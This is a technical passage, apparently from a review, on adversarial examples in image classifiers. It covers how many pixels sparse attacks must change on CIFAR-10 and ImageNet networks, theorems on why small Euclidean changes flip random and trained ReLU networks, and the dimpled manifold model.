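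In a deep ReLU network, as one coordinate keeps rising or falling, the input crosses a finite number of cells and then stays in the last one. The scores are linear there, so the class whose score rises fastest eventually wins. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each of which can rise or fall, giving 1,568 such paths. If the winners were spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit would win on about 157 paths. A trained network need not spread them evenly, and reaching a digit that never wins this way would require changing more than one pixel or stopping in an earlier cell.

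The prediction of m + 1 is therefore best understood as the number of coordinates an attacker needs to control every score using pixels they have not chosen carefully. An attacker who only wants a different label and can choose the pixels may need far fewer if each pixel can change by any amount.

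## How large the changes must be, and how many pixels it takes in practice

Daniely and Schacham object that the 2019 argument sets no limit on the size of each change. They give a linear example in which altering a few coordinates changes the classification only if their values go far outside the legal range. Such an input would be easy to detect, and a system might not accept it as an image.

In their example, an input has d coordinates between −1 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and assigns one of two labels according to the score's sign. Each weight is at most 1/√d in absolute value, and the input's score is at least 1. Moving k coordinates by Δ each lowers the score by at most kΔ/√d, so kΔ must be at least √d to bring the score to zero.

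For an input the size of an MNIST digit, √d is 28. The classifier has only one score, so by the 2019 argument, changing one or two coordinates should be enough. But a single coordinate would have to move by 28, or two by 14 each, and the legal range is only 2 wide. If the attacker changes 11 coordinates, as in the MNIST experiment, at least one has to move by 2.5 or more. To stay within the legal range, the attacker has to change at least √d/2 coordinates.

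| Input coordinates | Fewest that must change | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 14 | 1.8% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 28 | 0.9% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 194 | 0.13% |

These figures assume the best case for the attacker, in which every chosen coordinate has the largest permitted weight and can move across its full range. Coordinates that start in the middle can move by only 1, so the attacker would have to change twice as many.

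The example depends on limiting the weights, which forces the classifier to spread its sensitivity over many coordinates. Without that limit, a classifier could have a weight of 0.5 on four coordinates and zero on the rest. Its weight vector would not be longer than before, but moving one coordinate by 2 would lower the score by 1. We therefore need experiments to find out how many legal changes a real network can withstand.

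### Early attacks and better ones

Attacks that change only a few pixels predate the 2019 argument. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues introduced the saliency map attack, which ranks coordinates by their effect on the class scores and changes the highest-ranked ones. In 2017, the one-pixel attack of Su, Vasconcellos Vargas and Sakurai used an evolutionary algorithm to choose a single pixel and its new colour. Shamir and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing one pixel can change the label of most CIFAR-10 test images.

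Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest possible number of changes is NP-hard. The count also gives an attacker no gradient to follow, because each coordinate's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the coordinate changes and then stays constant. Their attack replaces the count with a smooth function, in which a change of δ contributes δ²/(δ² + 0.001). A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, and a change of 0.003 counts as 0.01.

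Like measured robust accuracy, every published pixel count is an upper limit on the true value, and better attacks have lowered these limits considerably. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) let several attacks change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each ImageNet photograph. A version of the saliency map attack raised the error rate of a ResNet-50 to 39.6%. Their own attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, raised it to 95.8% without using the network's gradients.

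### The November 2026 evaluation

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports measurements on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The attacker may give the chosen pixels any legal colour, and any wrong label counts as a success. The usual test combines two attacks that follow the gradient with the random search of Croce and colleagues. The paper adds a fourth attack, which uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels and colours for each swap, but keeps a swap only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. Each attack had 10,000 steps per image, on 1,000 or 2,000 test images per network.

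The table gives the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks, so it is the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 network | Pixels changed | Usual three attacks | New attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
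| *Trained against a maximum change* | | | | |
| ResNet-18 (two networks) | 20 | 6.3%, 7.6% | 4.6%, 5.0% | 3.8%, 4.2% |
| WideResNet-28 (two networks) | 20 | 5.6%, 5.2% | 3.4%, 3.1% | 2.9%, 2.6% |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | 20 | 8.9% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| *Trained against Euclidean changes* | | | | |
| ResNet-18 (two networks) | 20 | 7.5%, 4.7% | 7.9%, 6.4% | 6.4%, 3.9% |
| WideResNet-28 (two networks) | 20 | 9.0%, 13.7% | 7.5%, 11.8% | 6.2%, 11.1% |
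| *Trained against sparse changes* | | | | |
| ResNet-18, sAT method | 20 | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18, sTRADES method | 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

The standard network fails on almost every image when an attacker changes ten of the image's 1,024 pixels. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel raises the number of pixels the attacker must change but does not remove the weakness. Under an earlier version of the new attack, robust accuracy falls as the attacker changes more pixels.

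| CIFAR-10 network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a maximum change | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained against Euclidean changes | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Trained against sparse changes (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 34.2% | 19.7% |

The same attack reduces the standard network's accuracy to 21.8% when it changes three pixels and to 0.7% when it changes eight. By this measure, training against small changes lets a network withstand changes to roughly three or four times as many pixels.

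The two most robust networks were trained on images in which an attack had changed pixels by any allowed amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) ran the usual three attacks on networks trained by the same two methods and found accuracies of 36.2% and 61.7% at 20 pixels, close to the later figures. Either gradient-following attack alone left accuracies of at least 75% and 80%, so a weak attack again made the networks look more robust than they were.

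The ImageNet results cover three pixel limits. Each cell gives the robust accuracy against the new attack, followed by the robust accuracy against all four attacks together.

| ImageNet network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.2% / 15.0% | 3.3% / 2.0% | 0.9% / 0.3% |
| *Trained against a maximum change* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 10.5% / 9.5% | 4.0% / 3.2% | 1.3% / 0.4% |
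| ResNet-50, first network | 20.3% / 16.9% | 7.7% / 6.1% | 3.0% / 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, second network | 16.9% / 14.8% | 6.7% / 6.1% | 3.4% / 2.9% |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | 44.6% / 42.9% | 26.4% / 23.4% | 14.5% / 11.7% |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph. Apart from the transformer, the adversarially trained networks do little better than the standard one here, partly because adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, and those mistakes also lower their robust accuracy.

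The true figures are probably somewhat lower still. Across the 13 CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded on 455 images where the other three attacks had all failed, but it failed on 263 images where at least one of them had succeeded.

### Comparison with the predicted number

Changing three pixels makes the standard network mislabel more than three quarters of the test images, even though the values stay within the legal range. Three colour pixels have nine coordinates, fewer than the 11 that Shamir and colleagues predict for CIFAR-10.

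Adversarially trained networks are harder to reconcile with the prediction. After an attack on five pixels (15 coordinates), the three networks in the second CIFAR-10 table still classify between 45% and 71% of images correctly. The network trained with sTRADES still classifies well over half of its images correctly after an attack on 60 coordinates. The 2019 argument should apply to these networks too, because adversarial training doesn't change the number of classes and the networks are still piecewise linear. If the argument is right about them, many of their images withstand changes to 11 coordinates only because pixel values have limits.

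Results that count single coordinates support the same conclusion. Croce and colleagues changed 24 individual colour values in each CIFAR-10 image. A network trained to withstand changes of small Euclidean size still classified 36.6% of the images correctly. Another, trained to withstand changes with a small sum of absolute differences, classified 61.7% correctly. When they changed 24 whole pixels, these figures fell to 14.3% and 19.0%, respectively.

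On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the prediction of 1,001 coordinates is instead too high. Changing 50 pixels, or 150 coordinates, is enough to make the standard ResNet-50 misclassify all but about 3% of images. This is consistent with the prediction, which gives a sufficient number of coordinates rather than a minimum. These attacks also select which pixels to change and count any wrong label as a success, so they provide little evidence about whether the number of classes matters.

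### Reaching a chosen class

Targeted attacks are a fairer test. Croce and colleagues attacked two standard ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and drew a random target from the 999 wrong classes for each of 500 images. With a limit of 150 pixels, their random search reached the target for 98.2% of images on VGG-16 and 95.6% on ResNet-50. With a limit of 150 single coordinates, a gradient-based attack succeeded for 92.8% of images on VGG-16 and 94.2% on ResNet-50.

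Both networks use ReLUs, so the 2019 argument applies to them, and 150 coordinates is less than a sixth of the predicted 1,001. Changing 50 coordinates raised the two networks' untargeted error rates to 92.8% and 88.8%, so reaching a random class among a thousand took roughly three times as many coordinates as reaching any wrong class.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet networks, using only images the network classified correctly. The target for each image was the class with the lowest score, which is the most difficult one. The table gives the lowest average number of changed coordinates from any attack that succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

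| Network | Classes | Any wrong class | Least likely class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 10 | 14 | 35 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 141 | 691 | 4.9 |
| ViT-S/16, a transformer (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 165 | 631 | 3.8 |

Reaching the least likely class takes changes to about three times the predicted 11 coordinates on the CIFAR-10 network, but to fewer than the predicted 1,001 on the ImageNet networks. From CIFAR-10 to ResNet-152, the number of classes rises a hundredfold but the number of changed coordinates rises only about twentyfold. Much of that increase probably comes from the larger images, because the number for untargeted attacks also rises, by a factor of ten. In Daniely and Schacham's linear example, which always has two classes, the larger input alone would raise the number sevenfold.

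The last column of the table helps to separate the two effects, because both attacks in a row use the same network and images. Targeting the least likely class multiplies the pixel count by 2.5 with ten classes and by four or five with a thousand. Some dependence on the number of classes is expected, because the least likely of a thousand classes is a more extreme choice than the least likely of ten, but the dependence is much weaker than proportional.

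These comparisons also involve different networks and photographs. A cleaner experiment would train one network design several times on the same images, changing the number of classes they are sorted into. The transformer's attention layers are not piecewise linear, because they multiply quantities that depend on the input. Its counts are still similar, which suggests that piecewise linearity is not essential either.

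### How unevenly sensitivity is spread

If a network's score behaved like the one in the linear example, an attacker would need to alter at least 28 coordinates, or ten whole pixels, to change the label of a CIFAR-10 image, and 65 pixels for an ImageNet photograph. The standard networks mostly fail at three pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Either a few pixels have much more influence than an even spread would allow, or the networks are more sensitive overall than the example assumes. We can't tell which from the pixel counts alone.

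Gradients give more direct evidence. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses them to estimate how much changing each pixel could reduce the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The estimates have very heavy tails, with a few pixels far above the rest. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a normal distribution. It was between 11 and 31 for the CIFAR-10 networks, 55 for the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, and between 250 and 410 for the three adversarially trained ImageNet networks that are not transformers.

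Suppose an attacker picks pixels at random but favours those with high estimates, so that a pixel becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely to be picked for every two standard deviations its estimate rises. The choice is then effectively spread over 500 to 740 of the roughly 1,000 available pixels on the CIFAR-10 networks, but only about two of 50,126 on those three ImageNet networks.

However, a ReLU network's gradient holds only within one cell, and changing a pixel's colour may move the input across many cells. The evaluation compared the estimates with the actual effects of full pixel changes. The correlation would be exactly 1 for a linear classifier, but it was only 0.10 to 0.28 for the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against changes bounded in the maximum or Euclidean norm, and −0.21 to 0.04 for the ImageNet networks.

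| Network | Estimated effect of the top 0.1% of pixels on the margin | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against a maximum change | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Euclidean changes | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, trained against a maximum change | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, trained against a maximum change | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the pixels with the steepest gradients are more influential. Changing them lowers the margin by 0.110 on average in the network trained against Euclidean changes, compared with 0.013 for most other pixels. On the two ImageNet networks, changing the pixels with the steepest gradients made the attack slightly worse on average, so the extreme kurtosis there does not show that those pixels matter most. All these measurements come from images that had already withstood nearly a thousand steps of an attack,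 and networks are harder to fool on such images than on typical ones.

A pixel's effect is far from proportional to the size of its change, but the effects of different pixels roughly add up. When the attack swapped one changed pixel for another, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with a correlation of at least 0.95 on every network. The number of pixels an attacker must change is therefore about the margin divided by the average effect of the most useful pixels.

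A simple model in the same paper shows why the choice of pixels matters. In it, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attacker who changes 20 pixels succeeds only if at least ten of them are useful. A random set of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. An attacker who starts from a random set, swaps one pixel at a time and keeps every improvement succeeds after about 300 steps. In the 2019 argument, by contrast, almost any set of pixels works, but only because each pixel may change without limit.

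### Many small changes or a few large ones

Shamir and colleagues suggested that an attacker could keep pixel values within bounds by changing more coordinates by smaller amounts, but they left the exact trade-off open. In the linear example, the number of changes times their size must reach √d, so halving the size doubles the number of changes. If some coordinates have larger weights than others, the number more than doubles, because the attacker must also change coordinates with smaller weights.

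Heshmati and colleagues measured the trade-off by running attacks with and without pressure to keep each change small. The table again gives the lowest average counts, now in pixels, from attacks that succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. For the small-change attacks, the last column gives the average size of the largest change on the 0-to-1 brightness scale.

| Network and target | Pixels, any legal change | Pixels, small changes | Largest small change |
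|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, any wrong class | 6 | 48 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 network, least likely class | 16 | 114 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-152, any wrong class | 98 | 739 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-152, least likely class | 396 | 1,709 | 0.039 |
| ViT-S/16, any wrong class | 142 | 459 | 0.021 |
| ViT-S/16, least likely class | 501 | 1,373 | 0.040 |

A change of 0.032 is about eight of the 255 brightness steps. If the attacks without pressure to keep changes small moved each colour value by half its range on average, the small changes on the CIFAR-10 network were about 16 times smaller. They required only eight times as many pixels. For the ImageNet networks, changes 12 to 26 times smaller required about three to eight times as many pixels.

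The number of pixels therefore grows more slowly than the linear rule predicts, although the uneven spread of sensitivity should make it grow faster. The most likely reason is that large changes have diminishing returns. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where moving the top pixels to a new colour had less than a fifth of the effect their gradients predicted. The exact ratios are uncertain because all the counts are upper limits, and stronger attacks might lower some more than others. The standard ResNet-50 in the 2026 evaluation mostly failed when 20 pixels were changed, which suggests the count of 98 for ResNet-152 may be well above the minimum.

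Spreading the change over more pixels also shortens the Euclidean distance. Moving the 18 colour values of six pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of 2.1, while moving the 144 values of 48 pixels by 0.032 gives at most 0.38.

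## Why small Euclidean changes also suffice in ReLU networks

The 2019 argument works only for Hamming distance, because its route from one set of scores to another can be extremely long. Shamir and colleagues asked whether a similar argument exists for Euclidean distance. Most of the answers that followed show that a large random network behaves almost like a linear function around a typical input, so a short step is enough to cross the decision boundary.

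### A single step against the gradient

Suppose a network has one score, whose sign decides between two labels. The gradient lists the score's rate of change in each coordinate and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the gradient has length g and stays constant, moving a distance s against it lowers the score by gs. An input x with a positive score f(x) therefore reaches the boundary after moving a distance f(x)/g against the gradient. An input with a negative score reaches it after moving |f(x)|/g along the gradient.

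For a linear function, the gradient is the weight vector, and |f(x)|/g equals the length of x times |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and the weights. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 784, this is 1/28, so moving x by about 3.6% of its length is typically enough to reach the decision boundary, and 7% is enough for 95% of random weight vectors.

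The linear example from the previous section shows how different the two distances are. An attacker who keeps to legal values has to change at least 14 of the 784 coordinates. If every weight has the largest permitted size and the score is 1, changing every coordinate by 1/28 also works, and that change has a Euclidean length of only 1.

A real network's gradient changes as the input moves. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) bounds the resulting error by the length of the move times the largest change in the gradient. If the gradient never changes by more than a tenth of its initial length, the attacker has to move at most 1.11 times as far as it would with a constant gradient. If the gradient changes by up to half, the attacker may have to move twice as far. This stability is hard to prove for ReLU networks because the gradient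 jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

### Random networks with a few layers

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind. Their networks have independent, normally distributed weights, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input, some change no longer than about 1/√d times the input's length, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the label with probability approaching 1 as the layers grow. The attacker can find this change by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

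The gradient can vary in Daniely and Schacham's proof, as long as it never becomes too short. It is a product of weight matrices in which zeros replace the columns of units that are off. They show that if a random matrix has far more columns than rows, every large enough set of its columns still covers all output directions. For any one output direction, a matrix with 784 columns gives 784 random numbers, scaled so that the square root of the sum of their squares is about 1. Even if only the fifth of the columns with the numbers smallest in absolute value remained, that square root would still be about 0.065.

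The chance of a much worse result falls exponentially with the number of columns, but the number of output directions to check grows exponentially with the number of rows, so each layer has to be narrower than the one before it. Close to a typical input, most of the units that were clearly on stay on, so every layer keeps enough columns and the score must cross zero. The 2019 argument doesn't guarantee that enough units stay on.

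Bubeck and colleagues proved that small Euclidean changes suffice in two-layer networks even if the layers don't shrink. For ReLUs, their proof requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the input, but its width can be almost exponential in the input dimension. They also proved that one gradient step is enough to find such a change, which supports the 2014 hypothesis that networks are too linear.

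They scale each input to length √d and distinguish three ranges of distance. Over distances comparable to √d, the network's function may be very complicated. Over intermediate distances, much shorter than √d, the gradient barely changes. Over distances well below 1, the gradient's jumps as individual ReLUs switch on or off complicate the proof but do not affect the result. The score and the gradient are both typically about 1 in size, so a step of length about 1 reaches the boundary while the function is still almost linear.

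A rough calculation shows why so little changes. For d = 784, a step of length 1 perpendicular to an input of length 28 turns the input's direction by about 1/28 of a radian. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two directions with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, so the step switches only about 1.1% of the hidden units on or off. The contributions of these units have random signs and largely cancel. This calculation assumes that the direction is chosen without seeing the weights, but an attacker sees them, so the proofs have to cover all directions at once.

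Bubeck and colleagues add that the attacker could use the same direction for different inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of that unit's output weight.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. The layer widths may differ greatly, as long as the narrowest exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The required change is still about 1/√d of the input's Euclidean length, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

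After a narrow layer, a neighbourhood of the input has at most as many dimensions as the layer has units, so the proof has fewer cases to check. But narrow layers also shrink the distance over which the gradient is provably stable, roughly in proportion to the square root of the narrowest width. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof's width condition uses the 240th power of the logarithm. No real network is wide enough to meet this condition, so the theorem describes what happens as networks grow and gives no guarantee for any particular network.

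### A proof from symmetry

Daniely (2025) covers random convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* and notes that Montanari and Wu had already dropped the width condition for fully connected networks in 2022. The new proof relies on symmetry instead of near-linearity. Rotating an input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction, and the rotated weights are as likely as the original weights.

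The proof is simplest for activation functions that are odd, meaning a negated input gives a negated output. Half of an input's rotated versions then get one label and half get the other. By concentration of measure, nearly all of these versions lie close to one with the other label, and the original input is no more likely than any other version to be an exception. Daniely applies concentration to random weights instead of the random images used in the 2018 theorems, so the argument holds for any image.

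The resulting bound is loose. For a fully connected network with 784 inputs and odd activations, it guarantees with 95% probability that changing the input by 39% of its length is enough, compared with 7% for a linear function. In a convolutional network, the bound depends on how many values the input has at each position. A colour photograph has three, which is too few for a useful guarantee. The proof also does not show how to find the adversarial example.

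### Very deep random networks

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that random networks escape if they are deep enough. Each random ReLU layer tends to bring the representations of different inputs closer together. If two inputs are at an angle θ before a wide layer, the cosine of their angle after it is about

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

Applying this formula repeatedly to two perpendicular inputs gives the angles in the table.

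| Layers | Angle between the two representations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 71° |
| 2 | 60° |
| 3 | 53° |
| 10 | 29° |

When the network is deep and wide enough, there is at least a 90% probability that the scores of any two inputs of the same length differ by only a small fraction, so every input gets the same label. This makes the network robust but useless as a classifier. The theorem requires extremely wide layers and at least d³ of them, or about 480 million for an input the size of an MNIST digit. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and this extreme one.

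### Training that prefers a fragile network

Unlike random weights, trained weights give the training images higher scores, which moves the decision boundary farther from those images unless the gradient also grows.

Daniely and Schacham tested their idea on trained networks in a small experiment. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using MNIST images scaled to a length of 28, so that 1/√d of an image's length is 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because their weights are not random and their hidden layers all have 100 units. The result suggests that some of the sensitivity of random networks remains after training, but doesn't explain why.

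Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training a two-layer ReLU network on nearly perpendicular examples can converge to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. (This is Ohad Shamir, not Adi Shamir, who was first author of the 2019 paper.)

In the simplest case, there are as many examples as coordinates, say 784. Example i has the value 28 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. Half of the examples are labeled positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, fit these data perfectly. Each hidden unit takes input only from its own example's coordinate, and its output counts for or against the positive label.

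| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the unit's own coordinate | 2/28 | 1/28 |
| Constant added to the unit's input | −1 | 0 |
| Unit's output for its own example | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean change that flips the label | At least 14 | At most 2.8 |

In the robust network, the constant keeps a unit off until its coordinate exceeds 14, whereas in the fragile network an example leaves the other 783 units at their switching points. An attacker who starts from a positive example can raise the coordinates of all 392 negative examples by 1/7 each. Each negative unit then subtracts 1/196 from the score. Together they subtract 2, so the score falls from 1 to −1.

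The fragile network has smaller weights and constants, and training favours small ones. With the usual logistic loss, the weights keep growing after the network classifies every example correctly, but their proportions converge. Earlier theorems show that the limiting proportions satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 with the correct sign. Vardi and colleagues proved that when the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, every two-layer network that satisfies these conditions is fragile, whatever its width or starting weights.

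Adding or subtracting a single vector flips the network's predicted label for every training example. The vector is proportional to the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Since it depends only on the data, it works against every such network trained on them, which is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer.

If the examples point in random directions, the theorem covers fewer than √d of them, which is fewer than 28 for d = 784. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues tested up to 1,000 dimensions and more than 30,000 examples. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the smallest one, and a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of these. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

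The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could only memorise them. The robust network in the table also memorises its data, so memorisation alone does not explain why the boundary lies close to the examples in this setting. The preference for small weights brings it close. The theorem covers only the training examples and does not show how robust the network is on new ones.

### Directions that the images never use

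*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* connects trained networks with random ones more directly. When all the training images lie in a linear subspace, training doesn't change the components of the weights perpendicular to it, so they keep their random starting values. The paper proves that these components give the trained network a large gradient perpendicular to the subspace. If k of the m hidden units are on and the subspace leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused, this part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)).

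Real images come fairly close to this assumption. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variation, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. If MNIST images lay exactly in 153 dimensions and half of the hidden units were on, the part of the gradient outside those dimensions would have a length of at least 0.45. Before training, the whole gradient typically has a length of about 0.7. If images were scaled to a length of 28 and the gradient stayed constant, a move of less than 7 would reverse a score of 3. Such a move takes the image away from the real images of both classes.

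The paper separately proves that an adversarial example exists, because a large gradient at one point does not guarantee one. The attacker adds up the untrained parts of the weights of every unit that lowers the score and subtracts those of every unit that raises it. This gives one direction that works for every image. But the proof needs far more unused dimensions than hidden units. With 631 unused dimensions, it allows only three hidden units, which the paper treats as a limitation of the proof technique.

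The theory also suggests two remedies. One is to start training with smaller weights. Reducing their variance from the standard 1/d to 1/(2d²) lowers the limit on the unused part of the gradient to 1/√d, or 0.036 for MNIST. The other is to penalize large weights, which shrinks the unused parts by a fixed proportion at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, it would take about 74,000 steps to reach the same limit.

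The paper tested smaller starting weights on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. The boundary moved further away for attacks perpendicular to the images' subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly at all for attacks within the subspace. Leftover random weights therefore explain the closest adversarial examples in this experiment, but not all of them. (The dimpled manifold model, which Adi Shamir and others proposed in 2021, also has the boundary staying close to the images.)

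### Are trained networks nearly linear?

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that some trained two-layer networks are nearly linear at intermediate distances. The result again requires the images to lie in a flat subspace, and it covers only moves perpendicular to that subspace and the perpendicular part of the gradient. The activation function must also be smooth and always increasing, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

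They also measured how much the gradient changes in two large, adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. In random directions, the gradient barely changed within the usual limits on the maximum change to the input. Along the gradient, it changed more, but gradually. The average change was about the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many coordinates. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity, since the change did not grow with the number of coordinates. But in random networks the change should shrink as that number grows, and the measurements do not show that.

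Adversarially trained networks may also be unusually linear, since earlier studies found that forcing a network to be more linear makes it more robust. The trained networks in the previous section's pixel attacks were less linear than the random-weight theorems would suggest. Gradients poorly predicted the effect of recolouring a pixel, even though the Euclidean length of such a change is at most 1.7, well within the range where a large random network would be nearly linear in every direction.

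The attack in the same paper provides some practical evidence for near-linearity. Trying every class is impractical when a network has a thousand, so the standard test targets the nine with the highest scores after the correct one. Melamed and colleagues instead estimate the distance to each class by dividing its score gap from the correct class by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A class that is 3 points behind can be closer than one that is 2 points behind. If the first gap closes at a rate of 3 per unit of distance and the second at a rate of 1, the estimated distances are 1 and 2.

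They calculate this for the 100 highest-scoring classes and attack the nine that appear closest. On nine adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded on every image that the standard test had broken. On most of the networks it also broke a few more, which lowered one ImageNet network's robust accuracy from 59.90% to 59.84%. In one case, the successful target ranked only 52nd by score. The attack was also about five times faster on ImageNet. The speed is more informative than the few extra successes, because a single linear estimate at the starting image was good enough to choose the targets.

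### Slow progress towards a robust boundary

Even when training converges to the most robust boundary, it can do so extremely slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied about the smallest example possible. The input is a single number, the network has two ReLUs, and the two training examples are at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both.

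Gradient descent approaches this boundary, but the gap shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The learned boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while its denominator grows like ln t. If the numerator settles at 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, the gap falls to 0.1 after roughly 10⁵ steps and to 0.01 after roughly 10⁴⁴. With the standard random start, the numerator settles at 1 or more in about a tenth of successful runs.

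Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to do better because they could contain the same slow process. The example also shows only a slight loss of robustness, not fragility to adversarial examples. With a gap of 0.1, an attacker still has to move an input by 0.9 instead of 1.

### The same data, robust or fragile

The 2018 theorems apply to every classifier but make assumptions about the images. The theorems about random networks make assumptions about the classifier instead of the images. Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any distribution of images, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these cases the most interesting, because adversarial examples are puzzling precisely when people can do the same task without being fooled. Human vision is therefore not a counterexample to their theorem, though it is to some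 of the earlier ones.

The results on trained networks also show that the cause lies in the network and its training. In the example of Vardi and colleagues, a robust network and a fragile one fit the same data. When images lie in a flat subspace, training on the same images from smaller starting weights makes the network more robust.

The data still matter, because they determine which directions training leaves unchanged and which solution it favours. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Min and Vidal in which training does find a robust solution, for two-layer networks with a polynomial ReLU activation trained on clustered data.

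## Where the boundary runs near natural images

Natural images lie on or near the image manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) uses this fact to explain adversarial examples. According to the model, training first pulls the decision boundary very close to this surface, then bends the boundary slightly around each training image to put the image on the correct side. In this model, the shortest way across the boundary therefore leads off the manifold.

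### A boundary pressed against the images

The model deals with two classes and Euclidean distance. Shamir and colleagues trained a network on red and blue images arranged like a chessboard on a flat, horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. The resulting boundary was a nearly horizontal sheet that dipped just below the red images and rose just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

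A formula with one direction along the manifold, x, and one across it, z, gives the same shape. Suppose the images are at z = 0 and x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, alternately red and blue, and the score is

f = cos(πx) + 10z,

with positive scores for red. Every red image scores 1 and every blue image −1. The boundary is the shallow wave z = −cos(πx)/10. An attacker who starts from a red image and stays on the manifold has to move 0.5 to cross it, but one who moves straight down has to move only 0.1.

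Shamir and colleagues compare training to hammering a thin sheet of metal. If the boundary starts above the manifold, the images all lie below it, so the network labels them blue. Training then pushes the boundary down at the red images and does nothing at the blue ones. If the boundary starts below the manifold, training pushes it up at the blue images. In both cases, early updates move the boundary towards the manifold, and later ones shape the dimples.

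They add that networks develop a steep gradient across the manifold because it makes training easier. A steeper gradient allows shallower dimples, so the boundary has to bend less. The formula gives reason to doubt that this helps training. Replacing 10z with 20z halves the depth of the dimples, but z is zero for every training image, so no training score changes. Real images lie only near their manifold, so a steeper gradient may still help somewhat. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* offers another source for the steep gradient, the random starting weights that training never changes.

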